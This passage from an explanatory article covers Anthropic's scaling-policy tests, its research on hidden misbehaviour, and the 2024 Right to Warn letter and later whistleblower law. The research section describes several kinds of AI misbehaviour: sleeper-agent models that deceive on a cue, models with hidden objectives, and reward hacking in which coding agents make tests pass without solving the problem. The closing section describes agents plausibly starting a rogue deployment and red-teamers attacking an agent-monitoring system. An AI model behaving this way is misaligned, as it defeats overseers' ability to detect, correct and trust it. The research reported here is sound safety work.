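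To quantify "dramatically", Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024, computing power for training had grown 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing a further factor of 2.8 and improvements after the main training a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these give growth in "effective compute" of about 35-fold a year. A model would cross the threshold if it brought two years of such progress in one, or roughly 1,000-fold growth (35²).

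To show that a model is below a threshold, testers give it relevant tasks and check that it scores low enough. This works only if they have drawn out the model's best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. Better prompts, better tools or some extra training can raise a score greatly. Anthropic wrote of its own tests that "the risk of substantial under-elicitation is low".

Zach Stein-Perlman, who was comparing AI companies' safety commitments, replied in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that he didn't believe this. In its Claude 3 report, Anthropic had said it expected it had substantially under-elicited the model. In the October update, it acknowledged that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best, or asking it to reason step by step. But Stein-Perlman thought better elicitation probably wouldn't have taken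 the models over any threshold.

Ziegler answered that "there was significant under-elicitation", but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that the risk of crossing them was low even with better elicitation. He was correcting the policy's sentence more than defending it, and his critic had already accepted his conclusion.

The correction still matters, because good elicitation would have been a reason to trust Anthropic's later tests too, while a wide margin supports only one round of tests and shrinks as models improve. If time horizons double every seven months, a line of models at a quarter of some limit reaches it in 14 months. If they double every 3.6 months, it takes about seven months. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week on METR's tasks is already well past the two to eight hours in Anthropic's checkpoint, though the checkpoint covered a different set of tasks.

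Ziegler gave no scores in the thread, so readers couldn't check how wide the margin was. Anthropic had been more cautious in its Claude 3 report, saying that the model might meet some of the warning levels in ways its tests had missed. Another commenter pointed out that the autonomy test had only five tasks. A model that could do half of all such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five. But Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model managed it once in ten tries, which made the test more cautious than that calculation suggests.

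Stein-Perlman also criticised the new policy's longer interval between full assessments. Anthropic had extended it from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams test often instead of testing well. He accepted six months for the time being but expected it to be too long once models were closer to being dangerous. He also wanted strong outside auditing, because the decisions rested largely with the chief executive and one other officer. Ziegler said only that he had been involved in the update, so it isn't known which of these changes he worked on or favoured.

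Anthropic has since loosened the policy further. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that older versions tied each capability level to safeguards Anthropic had to have in place, and committed it to pause if it didn't. Anthropic dropped much of this in version 3.0, arguing that holding back alone while competitors carried on wouldn't make the world safer.

The July 2026 version still has a threshold for accelerated research. A model crosses it when AI progress is twice as fast as its fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors in late 2026 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. She relied on the public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D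 Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative.

### Hidden misbehaviour and reward hacking

Ziegler is an author of three Anthropic papers on what models will do when nobody is checking, which tests of their capabilities don't show. Evan Hubinger, who heads the Alignment Stress-Testing team according to his forum profile, is the first author of one and the last author of the other two. dblp lists Ziegler as eighth of 39 authors on the first paper and seventh of 35 on the second. His specific contributions to the three papers are not known.

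For "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), researchers trained models to misbehave on a cue. Some of the deception survived their best efforts at safety training, according to their summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*. A model that behaves well until it sees a sign that training is over was the first of the two dangers Ziegler had described to Filan in 2022. Because the researchers had planted the behaviour, the experiment was evidence about how hard it is to remove, not about how likely it is to arise. Three months later, Anthropic researchers reported that a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave.

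The second paper, "Auditing language models for hidden objectives" (March 2025), studied how well audits can detect a model's hidden aims. The researchers trained a model to pursue one such aim, exploiting known flaws in reward models, without revealing it. Because they had planted the aim, they could check the auditors' findings against it, which is not possible with an ordinary model. Anthropic has continued this research. In July 2025 its researchers described AI agents that uncovered hidden goals in tests, and in March 2026 they released 56 models with implanted behaviours for comparing auditing methods. A planted aim may still be easier or harder to find than one that a model picks up by accident.

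"Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL" (November 2025) studied misalignment that arises by accident, and reported that a model that learns to cheat in realistic training can become misaligned in other ways too. Reward hacking had looked like a narrower problem in the 2020 summarisation work, where optimising a policy too hard against its reward model produced bad summaries. Coding agents have more ways to cheat, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the intended problem. Cheating also distorts capability measurements, so METR searches its agents' runs for reward hacks, automatically and by hand, and has several people review the suspicious ones before it publishes a time horizon.

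In October 2025, Anthropic researchers described a counterintuitive remedy called inoculation prompting. The training examples show a model cheating on tests, but the prompts explicitly ask it to cheat. The resulting model doesn't learn to cheat in general, plausibly because it has learned to follow an unusual instruction that is absent in normal use.

That reasoning also suggests how such a fix could mislead. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model appears aligned until it meets one. Such a model would resemble those in "Sleeper Agents", except that nobody would have planted the trigger or know what it was. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) studied the original effect at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They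 found some of it without using a company's production training, and released their code, data and models.

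## The Right to Warn letter of June 2024 and what became of its demands

In June 2024, Ziegler and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked the companies to let staff speak about risks without fear of retaliation. The letter followed a scandal over the agreements OpenAI made departing employees sign.

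### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024. The company asked him to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which would bar him from criticising it. If he refused, he would lose his vested equity within 60 days. He refused, though news outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, traces how the story came out. Kokotajlo mentioned his refusal to sign in a forum comment on 11 May, and Kelsey Piper of Vox published the terms on 17 May. People who signed could never criticise OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed, which helps explain why so few outsiders had heard of it. In a legal analysis for Lawfare, Bullock and Arnold (2025) noted that the ban would have covered even criticism based on public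 facts.

OpenAI backed down within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, said he hadn't known about the equity clause, and promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the clause.

OpenAI also wrote to former employees about their agreements, but the wording varied. Zvi Mowshowitz collected several of their accounts in *OpenAI #8* (2024). Some emails released the recipient from the non-disparagement terms, while others said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", a weaker promise. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, was free to criticise OpenAI but apparently still forbidden to say that he had ever been barred from doing so. He asked the company for permission to disclose this and received it.

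Beth Barnes, the founder of METR and another former OpenAI employee, told Mowshowitz's readers that she couldn't recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting her decisions. She thought researchers kept quiet more because of confidentiality agreements, which covered anything they had seen at work, and because of a lab's informal power to make life harder for critics and their colleagues. Releasing people from non-disparagement terms changed neither the confidentiality agreements nor that informal power.

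### The argument and the four principles

The signatories listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. They wrote that AI companies know much that the public doesn't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The companies have weak duties to share this with governments, no duty to share it with anyone else, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories doubted that unusual corporate structures could overcome those incentives.

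Until governments can oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company that may be causing the problem. Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many AI risks were not yet regulated, so an engineer who reports that a company skipped a safety test it had promised to run may not be protected.

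The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* what kind of information he thought each one covered.

1. The company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. This covers personal opinions and public information.
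2. The company would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. This covers confidential information, including trade secrets that bear on the concern. Saunders wanted each report to reach the board and the outside bodies at the same time, so that the company couldn't bury it.
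3. The company would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public too, provided that they protect trade secrets. If managers said internally that they didn't care whether a system made fair decisions, an employee could repeat that outside, because it says nothing about how the technology works.
4. The company would not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

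Under the fourth principle, employees should use an adequate anonymous process first if one exists. Otherwise they remain free to go straight to the public, though they should still avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily. In Saunders's example, company policy allows 30 days for a reply to an anonymous report, and an employee who has heard nothing by then talks to a reporter while keeping confidential details to a minimum. The principle would not protect someone who ignored a working channel and posted trade secrets on Twitter.

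A company that accepted this would have a good reason to build an adequate channel, because it would have promised not to punish public disclosure until one existed. But the signatories didn't say who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed. The third principle also seems to permit some public statements that the fourth would send through the confidential channel first. Saunders acknowledged that these were principles, not laws, and that any company adopting them would have to work out the details.

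### The signatories and Ziegler's part

Thirteen people signed the letter, seven of them by name. Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Ziegler had worked at OpenAI, Ramana Kumar had worked at Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda still worked at DeepMind. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. Eleven of the thirteen were therefore from OpenAI, and none of its current employees signed by name. Nanda said that he had nothing to warn about at DeepMind or at Anthropic, his former employer, and had signed partly to make clear that the demands applied to every company. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

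Ziegler's entry reads "formerly OpenAI", like those of the other four named OpenAI signatories. Public records don't show whether he was working at METR, at Anthropic or elsewhere in June 2024. He was at Anthropic by October 2024, and AIWI's case study, which follows events into 2026, still places him there.

The Associated Press interviewed Ziegler on the day of publication, in a report carried by Newsday, and described him and Kokotajlo as organisers of the letter. Little is known about how the group formed or who wrote the text. Ziegler said that he hadn't been afraid to speak up inside OpenAI between 2018 and 2021, but that he worried about what had happened to the industry since. He said AI was "moving fast" and companies had strong incentives to "barrel ahead without adequate caution". He thought the race to sell the technology was pushing OpenAI and its competitors to disregard risks.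 He was also concerned about fairness, misuse, lost jobs and the use of realistic AI to manipulate people.

Kokotajlo said he had quit because he no longer expected OpenAI to act responsibly. Ziegler was milder, saying he was "less interested in scolding OpenAI." He hoped all the leading companies would take the chance to increase oversight and perhaps win more public trust. A week later he was a little more critical in Capital Brief's *'Our vision became less clear'* (2024), where he said OpenAI's safety research had begun with a very clear vision that faded over time.

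Ziegler had left OpenAI three years earlier and didn't claim firsthand knowledge of how it treated its staff in 2024. According to CNN's *OpenAI insiders' open letter warns of 'serious risks' and calls for whistleblower protections* (2024), he said it was "really hard to tell from the outside" how seriously the company took its safety commitments. That difficulty was a reason to want the reporting channels the letter called for, even if OpenAI was taking those commitments seriously.

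OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate was crucial. It pointed to an anonymous staff hotline opened in April and a new safety committee led by board members. Neither met the second principle, which called for a route to regulators and independent experts as well as to the company.

### The objection about leaks

Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, supported whistleblower protections but thought the signatories had made a serious mistake. In posts that Mowshowitz quotes, he argued that confidential information from a leading lab could be "outright dangerous" in the wrong hands. He read the letter as giving safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He thought a narrower request for freedom to discuss risks without confidential material would have been enough.

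He also thought it would damage trust inside the labs. Staff had long talked in public about the dangers of advanced AI, and leaders had allowed it, on the understanding that nobody would share secrets. If safety researchers announced that they might break that rule, product teams would stop inviting them to meetings, and the researchers would then know less about the launches they were supposed to make safer.

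Amanda Askell of Anthropic disputed the last point from experience. Colleagues included her in launch discussions, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. But her reply covers only objections raised inside the company, and Achiam was at least as worried about what staff might tell people outside it.

Hilton gave a better answer to the proposal for a narrower letter, arguing that the public has no good way to check whether companies keep their voluntary safety promises. His example was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its plan for testing dangerous capabilities. If a team doesn't get enough time to run the tests properly, that fact is confidential. An employee limited to public information could discuss AI risk in general but couldn't report the broken promise.

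Saunders responded to the fear of leaks by saying that public disclosure was a fallback nobody would need if the other processes were fair and responsive. Without it, he argued, companies could design a process that kept everything quiet. According to Mowshowitz, Ziegler also argued online that the aim was to create a procedure people would actually use.

Mowshowitz sympathised with the signatories and rejected Achiam's "carte blanche" reading, but thought the fourth principle went too far. He doubted that any company's promise not to retaliate would be credible, and expected the threat of disclosure to do a lot of damage. He thought an employee should break the rules in a true emergency and accept the consequences. He distinguished firing such a person, which a company might reasonably do, from suing them.

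The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggested. Nearly everyone wanted a confidential route to someone with authority, but they disagreed about what should happen where no such route existed. Achiam was right that the text left a lot to individual judgment. But "carte blanche" is an exaggeration, at least for companies with a working channel, because the fourth principle puts using that channel before going public.

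The letter also contained no specific allegation of danger, an omission Platformer raised in the headline *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* People bound by confidentiality agreements can hardly publish their evidence before they have permission, but its absence left readers with little basis for judging the letter's warnings.

### Non-disparagement terms after the letter

Companies have come closest to meeting the first principle, but the letter deserves little of the credit. In May 2024, before the letter appeared, Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting forced OpenAI to promise to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, except where the promise was mutual. In July, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that his company had been removing similar terms from its severance agreements since 1 June, three days before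 the letter came out, and that it would not enforce the old ones.

Also in July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that the agreements had illegally stopped staff from warning federal authorities. Five senators wrote to Altman about the issue. The SEC hasn't disclosed whether it acted.

Other companies have promised less. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on whether they let staff raise safety concerns despite such agreements. AIWI reports that in the January 2026 edition, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero because they had disclosed no such protection. OpenAI was then the only major AI company to have published its whole whistleblowing policy. It published the policy in October 2024 (AIWI also gives April 2024, the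 month the hotline opened), saying that it had "long had" one. AIWI's preliminary review found that the policy's protection against retaliation might not be legally binding, and that it was unclear how independent investigations would be from executives and the legal and personnel departments.

### Whistleblower law

Saunders gave evidence to the US Senate in September 2024 and attached the full text of the letter. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) asked for a clear point of contact for insiders and legal protection for those who use it. He also made the kind of specific claim that the letter had lacked, saying that for long periods he and hundreds of other OpenAI engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

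When the letter was published, California lawmakers were already considering whistleblower protections in SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, then signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. Under SB 53, a worker who reports a danger must reasonably believe it exists but doesn't have to prove it. In a dispute over retaliation, much of the burden of proof moves to the employer, and a court can order the employer to stop retaliating before the case is over.

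SB 53 still falls well short of the letter's demands. It protects reports to public authorities and within the company, but gives no general right to tell the press. Its special protections cover only employees who assess or manage critical safety risks. It does require large developers to offer those employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, which meets part of the letter's second principle.

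There is some evidence that the letter influenced SB 53, which built on a report by experts Newsom had convened. That report referred to the signatories' demands. Legislators had already included whistleblower provisions in SB 1047, so the letter probably strengthened the case for an existing idea.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would make restrictive confidentiality agreements unenforceable against people who report AI risks in good faith, and it would protect reports of security vulnerabilities as well as crimes. Workers could sue in open federal court without first going through private arbitration, and could win double back pay. AIWI counts the bill among the effects of the OpenAI case, though that case includes Kokotajlo's refusal and the SEC complaint as well as the letter.

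Federal protection was still only a proposal in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged legislators to expand it. The paper described a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired that January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, which is why the burden of proof matters so much in such cases. SB 53 might not have helped her, since it mainly covers catastrophic harm.

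Congress could also weaken what California has done. A June proposal by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would override state AI laws for three years and might affect SB 53. By mid-September, neither approach looked close to passing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found little consensus in Congress and continued opposition to regulation from President Trump.

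The European Union has taken a different route, extending existing whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of its AI Act. In November 2025, the European Commission also opened an anonymous reporting channel to its AI Office. Protection still depends on the reported conduct being illegal, but the act makes some failures to manage risk illegal, so employees have more to report. No known evidence connects these measures to the letter.

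### Access for outside evaluators

The second principle called for an independent organisation with enough expertise to judge a technical warning. METR, Ziegler's former employer, now plays something like that role. Its *Progress Report* (2026) explains that, for its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

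In October, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The same month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. This lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with outsiders who are qualified to assess it. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions.

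These arrangements are relevant to Achiam's fear of leaks. METR (2026) describes giving each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda", and using it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the people working on an evaluation can open its private copy of the code. Outsiders can therefore examine a lab's secrets without publishing them. The public still depends on what the company allows METR to publish, as Anthropic's cuts to the October assessment showed.

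Such access also depends on the companies' consent, whereas the signatories wanted a channel that employees could use even if managers objected. METR had tested unreleased models before June 2024, and there is no public evidence that the letter led to the wider access of 2026.

### Speaking out in 2026

People who leave AI companies now seem able to criticise them. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports.

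Their resignations are evidence about the first principle, since OpenAI's old exit agreements had forbidden open criticism. The resignations don't show whether someone could disclose confidential evidence of a danger and keep their job.

Current employees have signed public appeals by name too. In August 2026, Willison noted a letter asking the US government to support international work on pacing automated AI development. Its signatories included people at OpenAI and Anthropic, though signing takes less courage when the chief executive has signed too, as Anthropic's Dario Amodei did.

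Achiam argued in 2024 that staff were free to speak as long as they kept the company's secrets. That argument is harder to reconcile with his public objection in October 2025, after OpenAI sent subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were already in the news, but TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (2025) quotes Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, as saying he spoke "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".
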